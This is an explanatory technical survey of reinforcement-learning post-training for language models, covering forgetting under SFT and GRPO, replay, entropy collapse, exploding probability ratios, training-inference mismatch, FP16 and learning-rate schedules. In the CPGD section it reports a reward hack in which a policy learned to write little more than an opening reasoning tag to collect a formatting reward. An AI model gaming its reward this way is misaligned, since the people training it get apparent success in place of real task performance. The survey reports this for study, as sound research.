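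Reinforcement learning tends toward the same distribution without anyone computing it. In the two-behaviour model used earlier for reward hacks, training doesn't change the odds between equally rewarded responses, so correct answers keep their original relative probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient methods converge to the correct policy with the smallest KL(tuned ‖ start), but only for simple families of policies, which they acknowledge generally exclude neural networks.

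### Fresh data from the current policy

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested it on the other two tasks as well as on competition mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. REINFORCE is the basic policy gradient method, which uses the raw reward without comparing responses in a group.

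| Model and trained task | SFT: gain / drop | REINFORCE: gain / drop | GRPO: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
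| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned far more than SFT and still forgot almost nothing, so its advantage can't come simply from learning less.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues complicates the oracle result. In "Self-SFT", the starting model writes several responses to each prompt, and supervised training uses only the correct ones. Training the 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way on MMLU questions lowered its average score on the other tasks by 34.6 points, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Self-SFT should have caused very little forgetting, because its training responses come from exactly the correct distribution closest to the starting model. But KL(start ‖ tuned) was 39.3 for Self-SFT and 4.1 for GRPO, so the policy moved far from the starting model despite training on that data. A likely reason is that the model trained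 repeatedly on at most five fixed responses per prompt and learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they were sampled from.

Lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting in Self-SFT, but the model then performed worse on the new task, even with more passes through the data. Chen and colleagues got better results by having the current model write new responses at the start of each epoch, which let SFT reach its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting. Approximately on-policy data can therefore provide most of the protection against forgetting.

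### One hump or two

These results seem to contradict a standard intuition about KL. SFT minimises KL(target ‖ policy), while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(policy ‖ target). The second direction penalises the policy less for omitting parts of the target distribution, so one might expect reinforcement learning to cause more forgetting.

Chen and colleagues studied forgetting with bell curves on a line. Their target distribution has an old hump at −3 with 75% of the probability, representing earlier knowledge, and a new hump at 3.5 with 25%, representing the new task. They measured learning by how much the policy overlaps the new hump and forgetting by how much it still overlaps the old one, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

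The intuition is right if the policy is a single bell curve, because the curve has to move off the old hump to reach the new one. When its overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT objective and 0.70 under the reinforcement learning objective.

The order reverses when the policy starts with a second hump at 0.5. Reinforcement learning moves this second hump to 3.5 and leaves the old one largely intact. SFT stretches the second hump toward the target but also takes probability from the old one, reducing its overlap by 0.12. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result: under the reinforcement learning objective, the pressure on an old hump that is already correct shrinks exponentially as the humps move further apart.

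Language models can behave in many distinct ways, so the two-hump case is probably the better analogy. But even in that case, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when Chen and colleagues placed the new hump further from the spare one.

The analogy assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because its target already contains the old hump in the right proportion. A KL penalty would add the old hump to the target, but GRPO forgot about as little without the penalty as with it in all of Chen and colleagues' settings except Llama models trained on instructions. The simulation shows how reinforcement learning could leave old behaviour alone, but it doesn't establish that language models work this way.

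### The rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, tested a harder case, in which one model learns a series of tasks. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering datasets in turn. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points under SFT and 2.3 points under GRPO. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test outside the sequence, SFT lowered the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it to 48.3%.

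The comparison isn't entirely even, because SFT used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO and much smaller batches. SFT also learned some tasks better, finishing at 62.2% on questions about pathology images, compared with 41.3% for GRPO. Some of the difference in forgetting may therefore reflect how much each method changed the model. ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 12.1 points when the model reasoned before answering, but raised it by 1 point when the model answered directly.

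Lai and colleagues located the protection in how reinforcement learning computes its updates. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the original claim as one about negative examples: reinforcement learning pushes down wrong answers, whereas SFT only pushes up right ones. They tested this on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Current policy's own responses | Fixed responses from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
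| With negative examples | GRPO | SimPO |
| Without negative examples | REINFORCE on correct answers only | SFT |

SimPO, which trains on pairs of correct and incorrect responses, caused about as much forgetting as SFT. REINFORCE using only correct answers caused about as much as GRPO. The amount of forgetting depended on the source of the responses, and negative examples made little difference.

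A 2026 revision by Lai and colleagues gives a different reason, *selective updates*. GRPO skips prompts whose responses all earn the same reward, whereas SFT keeps training the model toward the reference answer, however far beyond its ability. The REINFORCE results count against part of this explanation, because REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 still updates on prompts the model always solves, yet it forgets little. But like GRPO, it skips prompts the model never solves, and skipping those could still help explain why it forgets little. That would also be compatible with the on-policy explanation, because a model that learns only from its own successes can't learn from a prompt where it has none.

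### How well KL predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL(start ‖ tuned) and the drop on other tasks. GRPO had the smallest KL and the smallest drops in each comparison, but KL was a less reliable predictor of which of the two kinds of SFT would forget more. KL values also aren't comparable across tasks. For the smallest Qwen model, GRPO on Countdown produced a KL of 34.9 and a drop of 0.9 points, while Self-SFT on MMLU produced a KL of 3.0 and a drop of 14.0 points.

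*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching models new facts. Larger KL correlated with more forgetting on one dataset, but on a biomedical dataset its correlation with forgetting of instruction following was often negative. Each correlation used only six data points, so both results are tentative.

One reason for the mixed results is that the new task's prompts are only a stand-in for the old ones. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound for KL measured on the old task itself. Let $B$ be the range of possible rewards on that task, $H$ the maximum response length in tokens, and $D$ the average KL(old policy ‖ current policy) per token on its prompts. Then

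$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H D}{2}}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, a change in average reward is at most $B$ times the *total variation distance* between the two policies, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of responses. Second, by Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most $\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$, where the KL is computed over whole responses. Third, this KL is $H$ times the per-token average.

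With rewards of 0 or 1 and responses of 1,000 tokens, a KL drift of 0.0001 nats per token limits the loss of accuracy to 22 percentage points. At 0.001 nats per token, the limit is 71 points, which rules out little. Low KL on prompts from old tasks therefore limits forgetting, but low KL on new prompts gives no similar guarantee unless the two sets of prompts are alike.

### When reinforcement learning does forget

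Luo, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier tests made forgetting look too mild. Lai and colleagues, for example, used datasets published two to seven years before the model, which may have seen similar material in pretraining. They built a sequence of five image-reasoning tasks from 2025 on which the starting model did poorly, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. These are the average accuracies for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters:

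| Method | Just after learning each task | After the whole sequence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |

The model forgot about half as much under GRPO as under SFT, but it still forgot a lot. Its final navigation score under GRPO was 15.3%, below the 20.8% it scored before any training. Its average score on a set of outside benchmarks of general ability also fell, from 59.5% to 53.1% under GRPO and to 44.9% under SFT.

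Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less forgetting in *Beyond Forgetting*. They trained 4- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on five sequences of reasoning tasks, with 500 updates per sequence, and performance on earlier tasks fell by only 2.5 points on average. The tasks within each sequence were closely related, such as different kinds of algorithmic puzzle, which probably explains much of the difference.

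The first-order effect of an update shows why relatedness matters. If $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ are the reward gradients of an old and a new task, a small step along $g_{\text{new}}$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the old task's average reward by about

$$\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

The old task improves if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and gets worse if they conflict. Among the ten algorithmic tasks, 82% of pairs had gradients that agreed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.345. As with reward hacking, a lower learning rate slows the damage from a conflicting task without reversing it, and slows learning of that task by about as much.

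Training on a single kind of task can cause forgetting too. When Phan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision model only on mathematical reasoning, its score on a perception task dropped below the starting model's after about 100 iterations and ended 7% lower. They also found that several published reasoning models do worse than their base models on perception and on robustness to altered images. Within a single run, a policy can also lose the ability to solve training problems it had already mastered. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) studies this by tracking how many of the policy's sampled responses to each problem are correct.

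*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another and found little forgetting with reinforcement learning but a lot with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

An ordinary reward can't steer the policy toward solutions that preserve old skills. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, found that responses with identical rewards differed widely in their KL divergence from the previous task's policy, and that this drift correlated strongly with forgetting. Reinforcement learning favours solutions close to the current policy because it samples from that policy, but after many tasks the current policy may itself be far from the original.

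One way to reduce forgetting is to limit changes to the weights that earlier tasks relied on. After each task, Luo, Wang and colleagues identify the weights that moved most and penalise changes to them in later training. Final accuracy on their five tasks rose to 67.3%, only 2.4 points below the accuracy just after the tasks were learned. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%, hardly better than GSPO alone.

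### Replaying old tasks

Mixing in old training data, as in InstructGPT, remains the most direct remedy for forgetting because the update then also trains the old abilities. How well it works depends on how developers replay the data.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues stored prompts from earlier tasks along with the policy's latest success rate on each. In later stages, they replaced part of every batch with old prompts that the policy solved some of the time, which are the ones that produce non-zero advantages. The current policy wrote new responses to them, and the batch size stayed the same. On the sequence of algorithmic puzzles, average final accuracy was:

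| Training method | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| One task after another, no replay | 49.9% |
| Replay of old prompts with old responses | 47.5% |
| Replay of old prompts with new responses | 63.3% |
| All tasks together from the start | 65.3% |

Replaying old responses was worse than no replay, which fits the earlier evidence for fresh, on-policy data.

Across all five sequences, replay with new responses raised final accuracy by 6.4 points over training without it. The gain came from learning each current task better (+4.9 points) and benefiting more from earlier training when the policy reached a new task (+2.4), while forgetting got slightly worse (−0.9). Sequential training had reached only 88% of the accuracy of joint training, and most of that shortfall came from weaker learning. A KL penalty toward the previous policy reduced forgetting but also reduced what the policy learned from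 each new task.

Replay also helps supervised training, though less. In a three-task experiment with a smaller Qwen model, Lai and colleagues replaced 25% of the SFT data with examples from earlier tasks. Average forgetting fell from 4.4 to 2.8 points, while GRPO without replay forgot 0.4 points.

For abilities outside the training task, it is hard to decide what to replay and how much weight to give it. Phan and colleagues mixed general data, including perception tasks, into reasoning training and gave more weight to objectives that were still improving or fluctuating. Their model ended 2% above its starting level on the perception task, instead of 7% below. Most of this difference may come from the replay itself rather than the weighting, because under their default settings an objective whose loss has just fallen by a third gets only about 10% more weight than an equally stable one that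 has stopped improving. The result also provides little evidence about abilities missing from both the training data and the replayed data.

Developers without access to the original data can have the model generate a substitute. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) trained a transformer of 2 million parameters on addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn, without storing any examples. Using the model's own generated text was enough to eliminate forgetting. A KL penalty on changes in the model's predictions for that text worked slightly better than training the model to reproduce it. The experiment is tiny and doesn't use reinforcement learning, but it applies the KL constraint to old behaviour, which is where the constraint should apply according to Luo, Wang and colleagues' bound.

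## Sudden collapse of a training run

Unlike reward hacking or forgetting, a collapse lowers the proxy reward itself, even though the updates are computed to raise it. Under the smoothness bound, this can happen when noise or bias in the gradient outweighs the signal, or when a step is too large. These problems can all develop in a run that started well. The signal shrinks when the policy's responses lose variety, extreme probability ratios inflate the gradient, and bias arises when the software that generates the responses and the software that trains on them compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

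### Loss of entropy

A policy's entropy at one position in a response is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, derive how a single update changes it. If the policy sampled token $k$ and the response had advantage $A$, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the entropy by about

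$$\Delta H \approx -\eta A\,(S_k - \bar S), \qquad S_i = p_i(H + \log p_i), \quad \bar S = \sum_i p_i S_i.$$

$S_i$ is positive for tokens that are already likely under the policy and negative for unlikely ones. Rewarding a likely token therefore usually lowers entropy, and rewarding an unlikely one raises it.

For three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, $H \approx 0.80$ and the values of $S_k - \bar S$ are +0.141, −0.332 and −0.321. Weighted by the token probabilities, these values sum to zero, so entropy stays the same on average if the advantage doesn't depend on which token is sampled. The expected change in entropy is −0.099η if only the first token leads to a correct answer, and +0.066η if only the second does. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens the policy already samples most often are also the ones that lead to reward, which becomes more common as training succeeds.

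*STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) derives an equivalent formula and attributes the loss of entropy to sampling, because likely tokens make up most of every rewarded response and updates that lower entropy therefore outnumber those that raise it. That can't be the whole explanation, since by its formula the rarer increases are larger and exactly balance the decreases unless advantages and probabilities are correlated. Its account of what happens next is more convincing. As entropy falls, the rare tokens that could restore it appear in fewer samples, so the decline is self-reinforcing. The responses to a prompt also become more alike and more often receive identical scores, which give GRPO no learning signal.

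Luo, Sun and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math for 5,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with one optimiser step per batch and no KL penalty. Entropy approached zero within about 1,000 steps under an improved version of GRPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 peaked at about the same time and then levelled off. Researchers call this "entropy collapse", but the run stalled rather than collapsing in the sense used here. That version of GRPO already filtered out groups with identical scores, so filtering alone doesn't prevent the stall.

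Their remedy, STARE, takes the least likely 10% of tokens in responses with positive advantages and multiplies their advantages by 1.1, but only while average entropy is below a target of 0.3. Entropy stayed near the target and accuracy kept rising until step 5,000:

| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved GRPO | 37.1% | 17.7% |
| STARE | 44.2% | 23.8% |

In a run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, STARE brought entropy back up to the target from about step 3,500, and accuracy improved with it, so lost variety can sometimes be recovered. The runs on 14- and 32-billion-parameter models lasted over 1,500 steps and showed the same pattern.

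The correction can also be too strong. Without the target, a multiplier of 1.01 was enough to slow the loss of entropy, but multipliers of 2 or more made entropy grow out of control. With the target, any multiplier between 1.05 and 1.5 kept entropy in the intended range.

Other remedies also act on individual tokens. Wang, Xie and colleagues drop the gradient of any token whose $S_k$ is unusually far from the batch average. The DAPO recipe raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets a token with a probability of 1% reach 1.28% instead of 1.2% before its gradient vanishes. Raising the limit does little when the software takes only one optimiser step per batch, as Luo, Sun and colleagues note.

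### Runaway probability ratios

PPO and GRPO multiply each token's gradient by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. Clipping limits that ratio on one side only. Suppose a token from a bad response, with an advantage of −1, has become ten times as likely since the policy sampled it. The objective is the smaller of $10 \times (-1) = -10$ and the clipped value $1.2 \times (-1) = -1.2$, so it uses −10 and the token's gradient is ten times the normal size. This gradient correctly makes the token less likely, but a few such tokens can dominate a batch, and because all tokens share the same weights, the oversized step also disturbs the policy's other behavior.

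Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, saw this happen with QwenVL2.5-7B, a vision-language model. They trained it on multimodal problems at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with eight responses per prompt and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. They compared GRPO and two related algorithms, RLOO and REINFORCE++, with several modified versions:

| Method | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | Unstable ratios, then collapse midway |
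| GRPO without clipping | Unstable ratios, then collapse midway |
| GRPO with ratios also capped at 3 for negative advantages | No collapse |
| GRPO with a drift penalty | No collapse |
| Policy gradient without ratios or clipping, with or without a drift penalty | Stable ratios, but responses shrank to almost nothing |
| Policy gradient with clipping, with or without a drift penalty | No collapse |

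The cap at 3 prevents the explosion by setting the gradient to zero for tokens with extreme ratios, so the policy learns nothing from them. The drift penalty grows with KL(old policy ‖ current policy), where the old policy is the one that sampled the current batch. It pulls extreme ratios back towards 1 even where clipping has removed the ordinary gradient.

CPGD, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, combines the drift penalty with a different objective. It replaces the ratio $\rho$ by its logarithm and clips that:

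$$\min\big(A\log\rho,\ A\,\text{clip}(\log\rho,\ \log(1-\varepsilon),\ \log(1+\varepsilon))\big).$$

The gradient of $A\rho$ is $\rho A\,\nabla\log\pi$, whereas the gradient of $A\log\rho$ is $A\,\nabla\log\pi$. With $A\log\rho$, the token's gradient in the example above would have its normal size.

Removing the cause of the collapse exposed a reward hack. Without clipping, the plain policy gradient learned to write little more than the tag that opens a reasoning passage, which was enough to earn the reward for correct formatting. Clipping prevented this even though it affected only about 1% of tokens.

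These runs are weaker evidence about why the ratios exploded, because it is unclear how many optimiser steps were taken per batch. Liu and colleagues give the sampling and training batch sizes as 128 each, which means one step if both count prompts and eight if the training batch counts single responses. With one step, the ratio is 1 by definition, and the computed value could have moved away from 1 only if two calculations of the same probability disagreed.

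### Training-inference mismatch

Most reinforcement learning systems generate responses with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and use a separate training engine to recompute the responses' probabilities and calculate the gradient. The two engines often assign different probabilities to the same text, even with identical weights. This difference is called *training-inference mismatch*.

Inference and training engines get slightly different results because of rounding. They add long lists of numbers in different orders and groupings, which can change the rounded sum. In the bf16 format, for example, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1.003, which rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds to 1.0078. The engines may also round at different points. *Where Rounding Happens Matters*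 (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes how software that merges two operations can keep the intermediate value in 32-bit precision, while software that runs them separately rounds it to 16 bits.

The sampling and training policies give most tokens nearly the same probability but disagree sharply on a few. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports tokens to which the sampling policy gave a probability above 0.4 and the training policy as little as 0.01, while the probabilities for other tokens in the same response differed by around 0.001. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, are especially sensitive because a tiny numerical difference can change which parts they use.

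Clipping can't correct this mismatch between the training and inference engines. Ke and colleagues point out that the training engine usually computes both probabilities in the ratio, so the ratio starts at exactly 1 however much the inference engine's probabilities differ.

### Why long responses make it worse

The policy gradient should average over responses from the training policy $\pi$, but the responses come from the sampling policy $\mu$. Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error, assuming that rewards are 0 or 1, that the total variation distance between the two policies is at most $\Delta$ at any token, and that the gradient of any token's log-probability has length at most $B$.

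1. At position $t$ (counting from 0), the policies choose the next token differently. This contributes an error of at most $2B\Delta$.
2. They may also have reached that position through different text. Each earlier token adds at most $2\Delta$ to the difference between the two distributions over prefixes, so this contributes at most $2B\Delta t$.
3. Summing over a response of $T$ tokens gives

$$\|\text{error}\| \le \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 2B\Delta(t+1) = B\Delta\,T(T+1) \le 2B\Delta\,T^2.$$

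Tripling the response length therefore raises the limit about ninefold. The true gradient is also a sum over tokens and can grow in proportion to $T$, so the error grows only about threefold relative to the largest possible gradient. The quadratic growth also stops eventually, because the difference between two distributions over prefixes can't exceed 2. With $\Delta = 0.001$, the limit in step 2 reaches that maximum after 1,000 tokens, after which the total grows linearly. Since $\Delta$ must cover the worst token, a single discrepancy like those in *LongCat-Next* makes the bound almost useless as a numerical guarantee. The bound is still a reason to worry when responses suddenly get longer, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' runs before the collapse.

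### Evidence that mismatch causes collapse

The best test is to remove the mismatch and change nothing else. Zhong, Ling and colleagues did this in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026). They built an inference engine called VeXact whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit, then trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with REINFORCE, once with VeXact and once with vLLM. The vLLM run improved until about step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534.

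GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same contrast. The training reward stayed around 0.93 with VeXact, but with vLLM it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. Using vLLM's own probabilities as the denominator of the ratio avoided the final drop, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Training with VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds and on a small Llama model.

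Removing only part of the mismatch between the two engines can prevent collapse. Ke and colleagues ran each engine with either compiled code, which merges operations, or ordinary code. Training was stable when both engines ran in the same mode and collapsed when they ran in different ones. They then changed where the training engine rounds numbers in one part of the network, the calculation that encodes token positions. This prevented collapse in all four Qwen-family models they tried and made each training step only 1–2% slower. Yet in the three models where they measured it at fixed weights, the average mismatch fell by only 22%, 9% and 3%. Some rounding errors must do far more harm than others, so average mismatch is a poor guide to the risk of collapse.

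### Reweighting the samples

When developers can't remove the mismatch, they can correct for it with *importance sampling*, which multiplies each sample's gradient by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

A response that the training policy would write half as often as the sampling policy gets a weight of 0.5. Weighting whole responses this way makes the average gradient correct. But the weight $w$ is a product of one ratio per token, so small errors multiply. If the log-ratios are independent and typically about 0.02 in size, the weight of a 5,000-token response is typically off by a factor of about 4, and that of a 20,000-token response by about 17. A few responses with huge weights can then dominate the update.

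The usual compromises set a limit $C$ on the weight $w$. *Truncation* uses $\min(w, C)$, while *masking* keeps $w$ up to the limit and discards any sample whose weight exceeds it. With $C = 3$, a response with $w = 5$ gets a weight of 3 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both methods reintroduce some bias. Applying the weights token by token reduces the noise further, but does not account for the possibility that the earlier text may have come from the wrong distribution.

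*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) compared these corrections on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20–80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In bf16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% training accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Token-level truncation delayed the collapse and raised the peaks to 82% and 88%. Masking whole responses prevented collapse, but learning was slow and accuracy never exceeded 95%.

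Combining the two levels may work better. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, truncating token weights and also rejecting responses with a large total mismatch nearly matched VeXact. However, they judged which settings worked by comparing them with VeXact, and most developers can't make that comparison.

The best limit also depends on how confident the policy is. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that mismatch acts roughly like a shift in a token's log-odds. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.027, a ratio of 2.7, but raises 0.99 only to 0.996, a ratio of 1.006. A fixed limit on the ratio therefore cuts off ordinary mismatch on unlikely tokens and misses large shifts on likely ones. Limiting the shift instead gave the best average score on three mixture-of-experts models.

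Reweighting has a harder time when the sampler's weights are out of date. Some systems generate responses while training continues, so the policy that writes them lags behind. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this lag from rounding by asking the training engine for a third probability, computed at the sampler's old weights. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps:

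| | 8-bit sampler | Sampler never updated |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Token-level importance sampling, truncated at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |

Ordinary on-policy training reached 46.5%. The rounding error stayed about the same size throughout, but the lag grew because each biased update moved the policy further from the sampler, which made the next update more biased.

In one study, researchers tracked the risk of collapse using the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2/(n\sum w^2)$, where $w$ are the importance weights of $n$ tokens. It is 1 when all the weights are equal, and a single weight of 12 among 99 weights of 1 cuts it to about a half. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, importance sampling kept training close to the on-policy result until step 11, when the effective sample size fell below a half. Copying the current model weights to the sampler whenever that happened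 prevented collapses that other corrections had not. The runs were short and used plain gradient steps, so the threshold may differ in ordinary training with Adam.

### Does FP16 solve the problem?

Qi and colleagues propose a simpler cure, which is to replace bf16 with the older FP16 format in both engines. The two formats divide 16 bits differently:

| | FP16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the exponent (range) | 5 | 8 |
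| Bits for the fraction (precision) | 10 | 7 |
| Largest value | about $6.6\times10^4$ | about $3.4\times10^{38}$ |
| Next number above 1 | 1.00098 | 1.0078 |

In FP16, adding 1 + 0.003 + 0.003 in either order gives 1.0059. But FP16 has a narrow range, so small gradients can round to zero. Standard software avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

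In Qi and colleagues' tests, FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. Training accuracy reached 99%, and different algorithms, including a basic policy gradient with importance weights, performed almost equally well. FP16 also made training more stable in larger models, in a mixture-of-experts model and in a model derived from Llama. Qi and colleagues conclude that floating-point precision is the root cause of the mismatch.

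Other results contradict the stronger forms of this claim. When Zhang and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B-Base to FP16, it collapsed much as it had in bf16. Training in bf16 can also be stable, since VeXact and the rounding changes made by Ke and colleagues both prevented collapse while keeping the model weights in bf16. Ke and colleagues also found that raising the precision of one intermediate calculation on its own increased the average mismatch in two of three models, even though they made the change to match the inference engine. Stability depends on how well the training and inference engines match, and finer rounding usually helps them match but doesn't guarantee it.

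FP16 may also reduce the sampler's lag behind the trainer. Rounding to bf16 keeps most small weight updates from reaching the inference engine, as the earlier evidence on weight changes showed, and FP16's spacing is eight times finer. Qi and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the reduction in rounding error in the sampler's calculations.

### Which warning signs come first

Developers would like a signal that changes early enough to stop a run before it collapses. The experiments disagree about which one does:

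| Experiment | What happened |
|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, several algorithms in bf16 | Mismatch grew before each collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | Response length tripled around step 110; mismatch rose and accuracy fell around step 300 |
| Zhong and colleagues, REINFORCE | Reward fell along with abnormal losses and gradient norms |
| Zhong and colleagues, GRPO with vLLM | Reward fell first, and the gradient norm spiked later |
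| *LongCat-Next* | Entropy, gradient norm and mismatch rose together |
| Ke and colleagues, four Qwen-family models | Mismatch rose as accuracy fell |
| Luo, Sun and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Entropy approached zero; accuracy levelled off but did not collapse |

Either a fall or a rise in entropy can be a sign of trouble. Entropy fell before the stall in Luo, Sun and colleagues' runs and rose sharply in *LongCat-Next*. KL estimates can fail to show the problem. In Zhong and colleagues' GRPO run, the estimated KL between the old and updated policies stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. The estimate stayed flat because the training engine had computed the probabilities for both policies.

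The experiments that removed or reduced mismatch show that it was a cause of collapse in those settings, but they don't explain why it grows. Li, Zhou and Lan found that the part due to rounding stayed nearly constant, but their measurements covered only 40 steps. Ke and colleagues, who also compared the engines at identical weights, saw it rise during collapses in longer runs. In Qi and colleagues' failing runs, one engine eventually gave some tokens a probability near 1 while the other gave them a probability near 0. Zhang and colleagues could suppress the growth with a lower learning rate, which suggests that changes in the policy cause it, perhaps by moving the policy into regions where small rounding errors have large effects. Mismatch and bad updates may well reinforce each other. Testing that would require holding the mismatch at its early level, or capping response length before the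 surge, and seeing whether the run still collapses.

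## When a constant learning rate holds and when it fails

Zhang and colleagues could suppress the growing mismatch in their runs by lowering the learning rate, but in many reinforcement learning runs the rate rises briefly at the start and then stays constant, sometimes for thousands of steps. Two reports seem to conflict on when this is safe. Both describe training *adapters*, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model.

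### What *LoRA Without Regret* tested

The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and adds their product:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The *rank* $r$ is the number of columns in $B$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale factor. A higher rank means more trainable weights.

In *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which trains every weight. Their reinforcement learning experiments used a constant learning rate without warmup. The algorithm was a basic policy gradient that subtracts each group's average reward and reweights tokens to correct for training-inference mismatch. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, and Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, which is larger and generally harder. LoRA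 performed as well as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1.

*Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) cites Thinking Machines Lab's work as evidence that constant learning rates are stable when batches are large. But the lab didn't compare schedules, and it doesn't give the batch size of its reinforcement learning runs. It tried a range of learning rates in every condition and plotted the learning curves for the best one, so any rate that destabilised training would be missing from those curves. The sweeps show that LoRA tolerates a wider range of rates than full fine-tuning, and that a well-chosen constant rate is good enough for these tasks. They don't show that a constant rate is as good as a schedule with decay.

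### A run that collapsed after 200 good steps

Kazakov and Javat applied GRPO directly to base models, without a supervised stage or a KL penalty, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Each batch contained only 64 responses, eight to each of eight prompts. They write that constant schedules caused "immediate policy collapse across all methods".

Their appendix shows only one such run, in which they trained Qwen3 8B on MATH with an adapter called QuanTA, which builds each weight update from several small tensors. The reward rose until about step 200 before collapsing almost to zero by step 280, and they then stopped the run. For all their main experiments they switched to a cosine schedule, which raises the rate over the first 10% of steps and then lowers it to 15% of its peak. They report that this eliminated the problem.

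Kazakov and Javat suggest that, without decay, updates stay too large late in training, when advantage estimates can become unstable. The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Their main runs lasted 674 steps, and in a run of that length the cosine schedule would still be at 90% of its peak rate at step 200 and 77% at step 280. In a longer run, the rate at those steps would be even higher.

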